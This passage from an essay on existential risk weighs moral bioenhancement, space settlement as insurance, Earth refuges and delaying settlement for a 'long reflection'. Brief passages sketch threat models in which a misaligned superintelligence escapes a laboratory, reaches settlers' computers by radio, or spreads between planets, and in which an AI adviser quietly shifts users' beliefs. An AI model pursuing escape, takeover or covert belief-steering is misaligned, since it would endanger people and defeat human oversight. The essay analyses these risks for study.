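2. Scientific progress makes it possible for ever smaller groups, and even single people, to harm millions. Cognitive enhancement would speed this progress up.
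3. Among billions of people, a few are bound to want to do such harm, unless humanity goes through an extensive moral enhancement.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably won't be soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the harm, until people find and apply an effective moral enhancement.

The words "in one respect" make this conclusion weaker than it sounds. Persson and Savulescu said they had not tried to settle whether the benefits of science outweigh the danger. Their practical advice, that research into moral enhancement must accompany research into cognitive enhancement, is a modest claim about funding. But in the same paper they say that removing the risk would take a moral enhancement that "extends to all of us", and that a safe and effective one should be compulsory. This suggests a much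 stronger claim about use, that nobody should have powerful cognitive enhancement until everybody has had moral enhancement. Most of the criticism concerns the stronger claim.

### How few people it would take

The third claim matters most, because it determines how complete the moral enhancement would have to be. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) expect that perhaps millions of people will gain the power to destroy life on Earth this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism, but they don't estimate how many would use it. Suppose a million people have this power, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. There would be one attack a year on average, and about a 63% chance of at least one in any given year. Moral enhancement would change the odds as follows.

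| Share of attackers it reforms | Chance of an attack in one year | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

On these numbers, even a treatment that reformed nine out of ten would-be mass murderers would leave a catastrophe practically certain within a century. If the treatment were voluntary, it would probably reform a smaller share, because the people who most needed it would be the least likely to take it.

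The expected number of attacks is the number of people with access to the weapon multiplied by the share who would use it. Reducing access from a million people to a thousand therefore helps as much as reforming 999 of every 1,000 would-be attackers. Governments already know something about restricting access to plutonium and dangerous viruses, and such restrictions can work without improving anyone's morals.

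In "Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out", the tenth chapter of *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Persson and Savulescu admit that moral enhancement could not realistically reach every dangerous individual. They therefore also want extensive state surveillance, even though it would reduce privacy, and limits on publishing research that terrorists could use. But if surveillance has to stop the last few attackers anyway, the danger from a tiny minority is not much of a reason to put moral enhancement first.

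*Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* argues that moral enhancement could make some attackers more dangerous and others less so. For instance, someone who believed that life consists mostly of suffering might become more determined to end all life if a drug strengthened their compassion.

### The argument about ordinary people

Another of the book's arguments concerns people who mean no harm. Humans evolved in small groups with simple tools, and their moral feelings suit those conditions. They care most about people they know and about the near future, and their sympathy hardly grows when the number of victims rises from one to a hundred. They also feel much less responsible for harm they allow, or cause together with millions of others, than for harm they cause alone. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* accordingly separates the dangers of deliberate destruction, such as biological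 weapons, from those that people let happen through apathy, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance.

Persson and Savulescu think that democracies will not deal with the second kind until most voters are willing to make sacrifices for strangers and future generations. They consider moral education too slow. In the 2,500 years since the first great moral teachers, morality has improved much less than technology. They think this is because a new generation can use its parents' machines after a little training but has to learn decency from the beginning.

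This version of the argument does not require complete moral enhancement, since persuading part of the majority might be enough to change a vote. It does assume that selfish people won't adopt cleaner technology. In 2012 Persson and Savulescu doubted that the Chinese government had enough incentive to mass-produce clean cars, because the cars would lose money for years. China now makes most of the world's electric cars, and many buyers choose them because they are cheap to run. Industrial policy achieved this without changing anyone's biology, although climate change is far from solved.

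### Whether harming is easier than helping

Persson and Savulescu supported their first claim with the Virginia Tech shooting of 2007, in which one student killed 32 people in a couple of minutes. They wrote that it is almost never possible to save that many lives so quickly. Harris calls this "manifestly absurd". In 2009 a passenger jumped on a man who was trying to set off a bomb aboard an airliner and probably saved all 290 people on it. The eradication of smallpox through vaccination will also go on saving lives indefinitely.

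Persson and Savulescu reply that such rescues depend on circumstances few people ever meet, whereas most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day. They compare a life to a house of cards, which collapses if someone removes a single card. An attacker can also choose the weapon, so a world that had vaccinated everyone against smallpox would still be vulnerable to Ebola or a nuclear bomb.

The point about choosing weapons is the most important, because survival depends more on whether defences keep up with the worst available weapon than on how often an individual gets to be a hero. Defences sometimes catch up. In 2011 Persson and Savulescu described an Ebola vaccine that had worked only in monkeys and had to be given within 30 minutes of exposure. European and American regulators approved an Ebola vaccine for people in 2019. That is encouraging, but an attacker could have struck during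 those eight years. Persson and Savulescu's first claim is therefore plausible for the most dangerous technologies, even if it is wrong as a general rule about good and bad deeds.

### What waiting would cost

In the 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 2% chance of a small gain and a 1% chance of losing everything. They thought it would be "almost crazy" to take part. Elizabeth Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, answers that the gain looks small only to people who already live well. Someone whose crops keep failing, or whose child has an incurable disease, could gain a great deal. Doing without cognitive enhancement doesn't guarantee survival either. Fenton suggests that stopping climate change in time might take cleverer scientists, economists and politicians.

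Persson and Savulescu responded that even a slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight. For those who accept that weighting, this answers the objection about poor people's gains. It doesn't answer the objection about survival, because the special weight would also apply to the risks of waiting. Settling the question would require estimating whether faster science creates more existential risk than it removes, and neither side tries to do this.

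Fenton also points out that moral bioenhancement is itself a difficult scientific project, so slowing science down until it is available would delay it. Harris adds that people would die in the meantime of diseases that enhanced researchers could have cured. Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever wanted to pause cognitive enhancement, and ask why people can't have both, with some of the faster research going into moral enhancement. That is sensible, but it gives up the claim that moral enhancement should come first.

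In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese propose giving cognitive enhancers first, under careful regulation, to scientists who are trying to develop moral enhancement. Once a safe and effective moral enhancement existed, anyone else who wanted a cognitive enhancement would have to accept the moral one too. The plan avoids the circularity that Fenton described, but it works only if regulators can keep cognitive enhancers from everyone else during the first stage, which they have not managed with the stimulants that students buy from one another before exams. And if the enhancement is genetic, it would help only researchers who have not yet been born.

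### Freedom and moral reasoning

Harris takes his main objection from *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Someone who can't choose to do wrong deserves no credit for doing right. Harris fears that moral bioenhancement would remove this choice, and hopes that he would not give up freedom even to survive.

Persson and Savulescu reply that a decent person who could never bring themselves to rob a stranger is not less free than a thief. They want to make everyone as strongly motivated to act morally as the most moral people already are, and for the same reasons. They also borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a person weighs the reasons and decides to do the right thing. Unknown to this person, a device in their brain would have intervened if they had been about to decide otherwise, but it was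 never triggered. The person could not have decided to do wrong, yet seems to deserve just as much praise as they would without the device.

These replies deal fairly well with a treatment that people choose, or one that works as gently as a good upbringing. They are less reassuring about a compulsory drug for adults. A person can object to the state altering their motives without believing it would turn them into a robot. The people running the programme would also be as morally flawed as everyone else. Persson and Savulescu call this a bootstrapping problem and consider it the greatest difficulty in using moral enhancement wisely.

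Harris also thinks that cognitive enhancement is a large part of moral enhancement. Racists, for example, usually hold false beliefs about other people, and education and law have made racism much less common without changing anyone's brain. Strong aversions can be useful too, since a person who felt none towards torturers would hardly be more moral. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* goes further, arguing that neither kind can be a separate aim because each partly requires the other. If so, asking which should come first makes little sense.

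Persson and Savulescu accept that reasoning matters, but argue that people often know what is right and don't do it. Their clearest example is hormonal castration, which reduces paedophiles' sex drive and so the risk that they will offend. They think greater intelligence could not replace it. They also reject the psychologist Steven Pinker's suggestion that reason would eventually lead even selfish people to respect everyone's interests. A clever egoist who finds an injured traveller in the wilderness has a good reason to rob him. This is probably right about individuals, and it is their most serious challenge to the hope that higher IQs alone could make the world safe.

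### What the drugs have achieved

Michael Kosfeld and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, in 2005. They gave men a nasal spray of either oxytocin or a placebo. Each investor could send money to a stranger. The experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and the stranger decided how much to give back. Thirteen of the 29 investors on oxytocin sent the maximum, compared with six of the 29 on placebo, and the average transfer was 17% higher with oxytocin. The spray did not make the strangers give more back, so it raised trust but not trustworthiness. A larger experiment in 2020, which one of the original researchers helped to run, tested 677 men and found no overall effect on trust.

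Oxytocin may also make people favour their own group. Persson and Savulescu report a study by Carsten de Dreu's group in which volunteers considered sacrificing one person to save several. Those on oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice someone of a different race than someone of their own, while those on placebo treated the two alike. A drug with this effect would do little to prevent war or terrorism.

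Antidepressants that raise serotonin levels have given somewhat better results. In one experiment, volunteers who took the antidepressant citalopram divided money more fairly with another person than a control group. In a 2015 experiment at University College London, Molly Crockett and colleagues measured how much money volunteers would give up to prevent painful electric shocks. On placebo, people gave up an average of 44p to spare a stranger one shock, and after a single dose of citalopram they gave up 73p. But the amount they would pay to spare themselves rose by a similar proportion, from 35p to 60p. The drug seems to have made them dislike harm in general more, without making them care more about others relative to themselves.

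Even a reliable effect of this kind might not count as an improvement. *What moral virtues should we enhance* (2011) points out, about an earlier finding by Crockett, that a stronger aversion to harming people looks like progress to someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results. It may look like an impairment to someone who judges acts by their results, because it could stop a person from harming one to save five. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, objects that if such drugs are moral enhancers, alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana can be too. Lowering serotonin made people reject more unfair offers in another game, so raising it might make them easier to exploit, which would suit a bad government.

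None of these drugs could serve as the first step the argument needs. The experiments measured effects on volunteers over a few hours, using small sums of money. Persson and Savulescu want an enhancement that lasts, extends sympathy to strangers and reaches hundreds of millions of people. In 2012 they admitted that moral bioenhancement worthy of the name was practically impossible, and in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (2017) they still described the research as "in its infancy". *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review, criticises participants in the debate for overestimating what is feasible and paying too little attention to side effects. Some researchers now hope for more from psychedelic drugs, but *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* is a plan for reviewing the ethical arguments about them, not a trial.

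Hormonal castration changes behaviour, but it acts on one desire in people whom a court or doctor has already identified. Nobody has a comparable way to identify people who would one day release a virus.

### Artificial moral advisers

A few philosophers would use AI instead of drugs. In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser, a program that would learn its user's moral principles, gather the relevant facts and recommend the action that best fitted those principles. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers preferred a Socratic assistant, which would question users' reasons and let them reach their own conclusions. Gordon and Ragonese mention "Socratic AI" among the technologies that might make moral enhancement more effective.

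Such programs work through argument, so they avoid much of Harris's worry about freedom. They could also spread far more quickly than a medical treatment. But they mainly help people who want to act well and are unsure how. They do little for weakness of will, which Persson and Savulescu consider the main problem, and terrorists could ignore the advice or give the program their own principles.

Savulescu and Persson had earlier imagined a machine without this limitation, the "God Machine", a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes the intention of anyone about to commit murder. It would provide the complete coverage their 2008 argument requires. It would also have direct control over every human mind, so building it would be reckless unless people already knew how to align a very powerful AI.

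Using even a modest AI adviser for moral enhancement would reverse part of the order that Persson and Savulescu proposed, because the AI would have to come first. A company whose program advised millions of people could also shift their moral opinions a little at a time, perhaps without intending to. Users would need some way to check which beliefs the program was steering them toward, and finding one is a problem for AI safety research.

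## Settling space early as insurance against AI and other risks

Safer AI, cleverer researchers and kinder voters would all help prevent a catastrophe, while a settlement on another world would help humanity survive one. If enough people lived on Mars and could manage without supplies from Earth, humanity could survive the loss of either planet. Because nobody knows when a disaster will happen, people who make this argument want to start settling space now.

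The physicist Stephen Hawking argued for settling space as insurance for more than a decade before his death in 2018. In 2016 he doubted that humanity would survive another thousand years without leaving Earth, and within a year he had shortened the deadline to about a century. Elon Musk founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002 with Mars as its goal. In its 2026 share prospectus, quoted in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal* (Ervine, 2026), the company promises "species-level redundancy" and says, "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs." Musk also has a financial reason to settle Mars. According to Fortune (2026), the board granted him a billion extra shares, which he can collect in full only if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and a million people live permanently on Mars.

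### Which disasters distance would help with

Beckstead (2015) explains in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* that a refuge helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people in the refuge survive it, and they can help civilisation recover when nobody outside could. Many disasters are too small to need a refuge or too large for one to help.

The strongest case for settling Mars as insurance is the risk of a large asteroid impact, because an asteroid would hit only one planet. But such an impact is very unlikely, and astronomers can look for asteroids and try to deflect them for far less than a city on Mars would cost.

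A nuclear war on Earth would not reach Mars either, but many people on Earth would probably survive it. Beckstead cites a 1979 report for the US Congress, which estimated that an all-out war would kill 35–77% of Americans and 20–40% of Russians in the first 30 days. More would starve if smoke blocked the sun and harvests failed. A settlement would matter only if the survivors on Earth then died out or never rebuilt an advanced civilisation.

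Distance helps most against an engineered virus, which can't cross space without a carrier. The voyage to Mars takes about six months, long enough for most infections to cause symptoms before arrival. The Moon is two days away, so an infected traveller could arrive feeling well, before anyone on Earth knew there was an outbreak. A lunar city would have to stop all arrivals at the first sign of an outbreak, which would be hard if it depended on regular deliveries or tourists.

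Distance would give settlers little protection from a hostile superintelligence. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be able to build self-reproducing space probes, so it could follow them. It might not need to, because it could try to reach their computers by radio, and a signal takes only 3 to 22 minutes to get to Mars. The settlers would rely on computers to keep their air breathable, and would probably get much of their software from Earth. They would also be short of workers, which would give them a strong reason to take capable AI systems with them. Beckstead counts runaway AI among the "overkill" disasters, in which a powerful enemy could easily kill any survivors.

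A Mars settlement might survive some AI disasters. For instance, a military AI might start a nuclear war by mistake, or a chatbot might help a terrorist make a virus. Mars would offer the same protection in these cases as it would against any other war or virus, but little against the misaligned superintelligence that worries Yudkowsky and Bostrom most.

### How much of the risk a settlement could remove

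Toby Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years in his book *The Precipice* (2020). These are some of his figures, with a judgement about a Mars settlement that could already support itself:

| Danger | Ord's 2020 estimate | Would the settlement survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Probably not |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Yes, if no carrier arrived |
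| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes |

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are not objective or precise and show only the right order of magnitude.

If AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war were the only risks, and were independent, humanity's chance of surviving all three would be 0.9 × 0.967 × 0.999, or about 86.9%. A settlement that fully protected humanity from pandemics and nuclear war from the first day of the century, but not at all from AI, would raise the chance to 90%. That would remove 3.1 of the 13.1 percentage points of risk, less than a quarter. AI safety research could do as much by cutting the risk from AI from 10% to 6.8%.

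*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* reports that Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe at one in six. If a settlement removed every danger except AI, including those nobody has thought of yet, it would lower the total from about 16.7% to 10%. This 40% reduction is a generous upper limit. For example, Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent tyranny, and a tyrant who controlled Earth might well control access to space too.

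The settlement also can't protect anyone until it can support itself. If that took fifty years and the danger were spread evenly over the century, the gain in the three-risk example would fall from 3.1 points to about 1.5. A higher estimate for AI shrinks the gain as well, because AI could still kill the people who survive a pandemic. With Paul Christiano's estimate of one in two instead of Ord's one in ten, the gain would be only 1.7 points even if the settlement were ready at once.

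In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord declined to give new risk estimates because none had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because emissions were no longer following the worst path. He thought the nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine and the coming end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia. The picture for pandemics and AI was mixed, in his view. AI companies were racing, but governments had begun to pay attention. He also thought language models might level off near human ability without some new approach. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with that view, so his earlier estimate of one in ten for AI may now be too low. His revised view of nuclear war strengthens the case for settlement only slightly, since doubling his earlier estimate of one in a thousand would still leave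 a small risk.

A million people on Mars would be about one in 8,000 of those alive today. On a person-affecting view, a plan that saves only them is worth very little, however well it works, so the case for settlement depends almost entirely on the impersonal view. Beckstead makes a similar argument about bunkers, which would cost a great deal per life saved but perhaps little per future generation.

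### Garrett's argument that AI gets there first

The astronomer Michael Garrett agrees that settlements would help, but doubts that any civilisation builds them in time. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, starts from the fact that we have detected no other civilisations. He assumes that others arise in the Milky Way and develop AI early in their technical history. He argues that AI improves quickly because it depends mostly on computing and information, while space travel advances more slowly because of constraints on energy and materials, radiation, and the needs of living bodies. On his account, superintelligence arrives within decades but a second self-sustaining home takes many decades or centuries, so nearly every civilisation develops its most dangerous invention while it still lives on one planet.

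Garrett then estimates how many civilisations would be broadcasting at any moment. He uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fractions that lead to planets, life and technology, and then by the number of years *L* for which a civilisation transmits. With optimistic values for the fractions, the equation reduces to

*N* ≈ 0.01 × *L*

where *N* is the number of civilisations transmitting now. If AI ends each one after 100 to 200 years, *N* is 1 or 2, which fits the failure of radio searches to find anybody.

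The fit is weak evidence, because other values fit too. If civilisations lasted 10,000 years, the same formula would give only 100 among at least 100 billion stars. Garrett explains that present telescopes see too little of the sky at once to find a handful of civilisations. He also notes that biologists prefer much smaller values, by many orders of magnitude, for the formula's life-related fractions. With those values, the galaxy would be silent even if no civilisation had ever built an AI.

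Garrett's theory also faces the usual objection to AI as the Great Filter, that a superintelligence that defeated its makers would itself be visible. He even remarks that machines would be especially well suited to exploring the galaxy. The clearest way he gives for both the AI and its makers to perish is a nuclear war that AI escalates before it can survive without people. That could happen, but to be the Great Filter it would have to happen to nearly every civilisation. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a reply, agrees that the danger is real. It argues that any civilisation that got past this stage would have good reasons to send out at least a few quiet probes, so astronomers might not see it.

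Garrett's remark that machines travel through space more easily than people also weakens his hope that settlements would protect people from AI. He suggests that if one planet fell to a misaligned AI, people on the others could learn from the failure, and that remote outposts could serve as test sites for dangerous AI. But if he is right about machines, a superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory on Mars could reach Earth, and one that escaped on Earth could reach Mars. Settlements would offer better protection against an AI that is dangerous but not yet clever enough to leave its planet, but such systems are also the ones people have some hope of containing on Earth.

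The progress of rockets and AI on Earth is enough to support Garrett's point about speed, whether or not aliens exist. That point undermines the idea of settling space first as a defence against AI. Garrett describes becoming a multiplanetary species as "arguably more vital" than developing AI, but he calls for strict global regulation because a civilisation that wants a second planet first has to slow AI down. He isn't hopeful, and thinks regulation may prove impossible.

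### What self-sufficiency requires

The smallest published estimates of a viable population sound encouragingly low. Beckstead quotes the economist Robin Hanson's view that a permanent refuge for as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances in a range of disasters. The Americas and Polynesia may each have had fewer than 100 founders. In 2020, the engineer Jean-Marc Salotti calculated that 110 settlers on Mars might have enough working hours to keep themselves alive.

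But the first Americans could breathe the air and hunt. Hanson thinks that 100 survivors on Earth could not support an industrial society and might have to begin again as hunter-gatherers. Mars has no breathable air and nothing to hunt, so settlers there could not survive without industry. They would have to make or repair everything their lives depended on, including pumps, seals, medicines, solar panels and eventually computer chips. Salotti's figure depends on people sharing tasks and equipment very efficiently, so an epidemic, a feud or the death of the only surgeon could endanger a settlement of that size.

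Musk's figure of a million people is a more realistic estimate of how many a settlement would need to run its own industry, though nobody has shown that it is the right number. Moving that many people to Mars would also be very hard. At a hundred people per ship, it would take 10,000 flights. Ships can leave for Mars only about every 26 months, so over twenty years SpaceX would have nine chances to launch and would need to send about 1,100 passenger ships each time, plus cargo ships. Births on Mars could reduce the number of flights, but nobody knows whether people can safely have children in gravity about three-eighths as strong as Earth's.

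A settlement that still needed deliveries from Earth would fail as insurance, because a war or pandemic that stopped the ships would eventually kill the settlers too. Settlement therefore provides insurance only after the last necessary delivery arrives, which could be decades after the first landing.

### The timetables in late 2026

SpaceX's dates for reaching Mars have slipped repeatedly. Kelvey recalls in *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan* that Musk proposed in 2016 to land a capsule on Mars by 2018, and a year later suggested that the much larger Starship could land in 2022. *Musk Embraces the Moon* describes a later plan to send five uncrewed ships in 2026 and people in 2028.

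On 8 February 2026, Musk announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus from Mars to the Moon. He thought a "self-growing city" might take less than ten years to build on the Moon and more than twenty on Mars. In the post, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Abandons Mars Priority* (2026), he explained that rockets can leave for the Moon every ten days, so engineers can learn from their mistakes much faster. That is a sensible reason, but the Moon is a weaker refuge from a pandemic than Mars.

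By July Musk was more hopeful again. According to TMTPost's *马斯克绘太空蓝图*, a Chinese news report, he expected astronauts on the Moon in two to three years, people on Mars within five, and a self-sufficient lunar city within ten. He expected thousands of people to reach Mars in 10 to 12 years. *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (Folk, 2026) reported that he also hoped to take tens of thousands to the Moon within a decade, and that he admitted this was a fairly outrageous number when only a dozen or so people had ever been there.

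SpaceX is more careful when it addresses investors. In a confidential filing, it warned them that settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technology and may never be commercially viable (Wang, 2026, *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*). *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (Jones, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the rocket had reached orbit but still had major capabilities to demonstrate. Starship has to refuel in space to go beyond Earth orbit, and SpaceX had repeatedly delayed tests of this.

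Even if Musk's dates are right this time, a self-sufficient lunar city would come in 2036 and a city on Mars after 2046. By the end of Christiano's three years, a few astronauts might be visiting the Moon. AI could speed up the engineering, as Garrett expects, but then the settlement would be built after the AI it was supposed to protect people from. So space settlement can come before superintelligence only if governments hold AI back for at least a decade or two, and probably much longer.

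### The same company builds the rockets and the AI

A refuge from AI should also be independent of the people who build AI. SpaceX's position became awkward on 2 February 2026, when it acquired xAI, Musk's AI company (SpaceX, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Musk announced the turn to the Moon six days later. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) describes the purchase as part of a plan to focus on data centres in orbit.

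City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions* quotes SpaceX as saying it believes a lunar presence "will enable terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth" and serve as a stepping stone to Mars. Musk's second share award, of 300 million shares, depends partly on data centres in space with 100 terawatts of power, nearly thirty times the world's average electricity use. He would collect one award for housing a million people on Mars and the other for a vast expansion of AI. He held about 85% of the company's votes before the share sale, so other shareholders could do little to change the order in which it pursues these goals.

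A settlement could still be useful against a virus, and the AI business might pay for rockets that nobody would otherwise fund. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, expected space refuges to be very expensive and suggested a similar approach, "piggybacking" them on missions that would fly anyway for science, politics or commerce. But if an AI company pays for the mission, the mission increases the largest risk in Ord's table to insure against the smaller ones. The settlement would also run on the AI company's machines from the start.

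Investors who buy SpaceX shares for its satellites and data centres would probably not have given the money to AI safety, so the company's spending takes little from that field. But a donor or government with another million dollars to spend does have to choose between space settlement and AI safety, and could also consider refuges that are cheaper than a space settlement.

### Refuges on Earth

After almost any disaster, Earth would still be a better place to live than Mars. Small mammals survived the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and they still had air, water and food. Beckstead quotes the risk researcher Jason Matheny, who suggested in 2007 that refuges on Earth might be more cost-effective than refuges in space.

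Baum and colleagues compare underground, underwater and space refuges. Ideally, they argue, a refuge would be completely independent of the Earth's surface, which may be poisoned, infected or full of desperate people. A bunker can achieve this if its occupants produce their own food, perhaps by chemical synthesis, and pipe their waste heat into groundwater or ice. Some people should live there all the time, since a disaster may give no warning. All of this is difficult, but it is easier to get spare parts to a mine than to a refuge in space.

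Governments also know how to build much of what a refuge on Earth needs. The United States spent billions of dollars on a network of Cold War bunkers, and Switzerland has communal shelters for its whole population, though they hold only a few months' food. By contrast, the International Space Station has cost more than $100 billion and normally houses about seven people, who depend on deliveries. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* rates converted nuclear submarines among the most cost-effective refuges. Existing nuclear submarines carry more than 100 people and can stay underwater for over 90 days.

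Some refuges need no construction. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* looks at places that kept Covid-19 out for long periods, including China and Western Australia. They had large populations and working industries, which a bunker lacks. But China later struggled to contain the Omicron variant, and Western Australia eventually opened its borders. A deadlier virus would give people stronger reasons to keep a border shut, but it might also spread before anyone noticed it.

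Beckstead doubts that even Earth refuges would add much protection. Submarine crews, survivalists and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already provide some, and he can think of very few disasters that would kill everyone except the people in a special shelter. He guesses that ordinary work on biosecurity, nuclear security and emergency food production would do more good. His best case for a refuge is a pandemic after which only its occupants could rebuild an advanced civilisation. A Mars city of a million people could rebuild better than a hundred people in a mine, because it would still have universities and factories. It would also survive a few disasters that a bunker would not, such as Bostrom's self-copying robots, as long as they stayed on Earth. But a finished city is decades away at best, while a government could have a sealed bunker in a few years.

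Both kinds of refuge need a life-support system that works for years without outside help, and nobody has yet demonstrated one. When eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a large greenhouse in Arizona, for two years from 1991, the oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump more in. People who want to settle Mars could develop such a system far more cheaply in a desert or a mine than on Mars, and if it worked, the test site would itself be a refuge.

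## Holding back space settlement until AI is safe

Some longtermists who hope that humanity will spread through space would still hold settlement back until AI is safe, and perhaps much longer, so that people can first decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Some critics expect settlement to bring war or suffering on a huge scale and would put it off for as long as possible.

### The price of a delay

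The impersonal view can seem to forbid any delay in settling space. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) pointed out that the stars are already burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. His cautious estimate assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10^13 stars, and that 10^10 people could live around an average star. The supercluster could then hold 10^23 people at a time. A century lasts about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so if each person lives for a century, every second of delay loses more than 10^13 (ten trillion) potential lives.

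Bostrom's larger estimate assumes that people could live as software. He cites estimates that one star could power 10^42 computer operations per second and that a human brain performs at most 10^17. One star could then support 10^25 minds and the supercluster 10^38, which he converts to a loss of about 10^29 lives per second of delay.

These figures look like an argument for rushing, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. A delay loses a small part of a very long future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose that humanity has a probability *p* of surviving to settle space, and that space could then support people until *T* years from now. If waiting *d* years raises the probability of survival by Δ, the wait is worthwhile as long as

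*d* < *T* × Δ / (*p* + Δ)

If *T* is a billion years, *p* is 80% and Δ is one percentage point, a delay of up to about 12 million years would be worthwhile. Bostrom puts the figure at over 10 million years and concludes that a utilitarian's first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk.

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) estimated how many galaxies would become unreachable if we delayed settlement. The accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. A ship that left now at nearly the speed of light could still reach any of about 20 billion galaxies, but about three of them move out of reach each year, a loss of about one part in five billion. The first two rows below are calculated from this yearly rate, and the others are Ord's own figures.

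| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000002% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |

Ord therefore sees no reason to rush. Waiting a century would be worthwhile if it improved humanity's chance of success by one part in 50 million. He counts only the galaxies lost by waiting, not the starlight wasted in the meantime. His figures also assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as most cosmologists expect.

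Both calculations matter only if waiting reduces the danger from AI. If it didn't, humanity would give up the galaxies for nothing. If early settlements would protect people from other disasters, delaying them could raise existential risk. So the case for waiting depends on what people would do with the time.

### The long reflection

One proposal is to use the delay for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, safe from extinction, would decide what to do before acting irreversibly. Ord makes it the second of three stages in *The Precipice*. Humanity would first reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there, then reflect, and only then set out to fulfil its potential. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which the philosopher William MacAskill describes the idea. In one, he imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating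 what is valuable. In another, he suggests perhaps a million years, which on Ord's figures would mean losing one galaxy in 5,000.

MacAskill wants people to reflect before settling space because thoughtful people have been confident about terrible moral views. Aristotle worked hard on moral questions and still defended slavery. If people settled the galaxy while making a similar mistake, they could carry it to billions of planets. He compares the reflection to the time someone spends choosing a career, since ten thousand years is like a few minutes' thought for a species that may last billions. He thinks it would be reckless to tell a superintelligence to find out what is right and then do it. He would rather have AI systems supply arguments and leave the judgement to people, at least at first.

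*For A Deep Reflection*, an online essay, gives an example of how much could depend on the answer. Under totalism, a leading view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Critical-level views subtract a threshold from each person's wellbeing before adding it up, so lives below the threshold lower the total. If the threshold is 1, a trillion barely happy lives at 0.5 add half a trillion to the total on the first view and subtract half a trillion on the second. Settlers acting on totalism could therefore fill whole galaxies with lives that, on a critical-level view, it would have been better not to create.

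The essay also proposes a much shorter wait, because a few years of reflection with advanced AI might achieve more than a thousand years without it. A reader replied that AI isn't good at creative thinking. That is hard to maintain after the mathematical discoveries of 2026, although we have no way to check a moral theory as a computer checks a proof. The reader's better point was that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against experience. Slavery ended through revolts, campaigns and a civil war as well as through philosophy. This is a reason to let societies try different ways of living during the wait, and *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes MacAskill's 2022 book as favouring such experiments. But people can run them on Earth, where others can see the results and change course.

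### Why the first settlers might matter so much

These questions could become urgent within a decade or two. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, predicts that AI will fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Space industry would then arrive far sooner than most people expect, and one of the paper's concerns is who would own it. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's output, so a country or company that used a temporary lead to seize the best sites and materials in the solar system could come to dominate everyone else without fighting. The paper compares this to Russia, which expanded its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons, and remains powerful largely because of that land.

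The paper suggests that a settled star system beyond our own would be easier to defend than to attack, so whoever arrived first could keep it indefinitely. The first ships would need to carry only information and machines that could start a civilisation on arrival, not people.

Bentham's Bulldog (2025) builds on this work in *The Most Important Thing We'll Ever Do*, arguing that if a century of progress might take a decade, anyone who thought space development plausible this century should now consider it plausible within twenty years. Whoever got there first would control enormous resources and would almost certainly hold some badly mistaken moral views. Bentham's Bulldog therefore recommends a long reflection first, and training AI systems to take moral uncertainty seriously. Most of the essay's reasoning comes from Forethought, where its author had applied for a job, so it adds little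 independent support.

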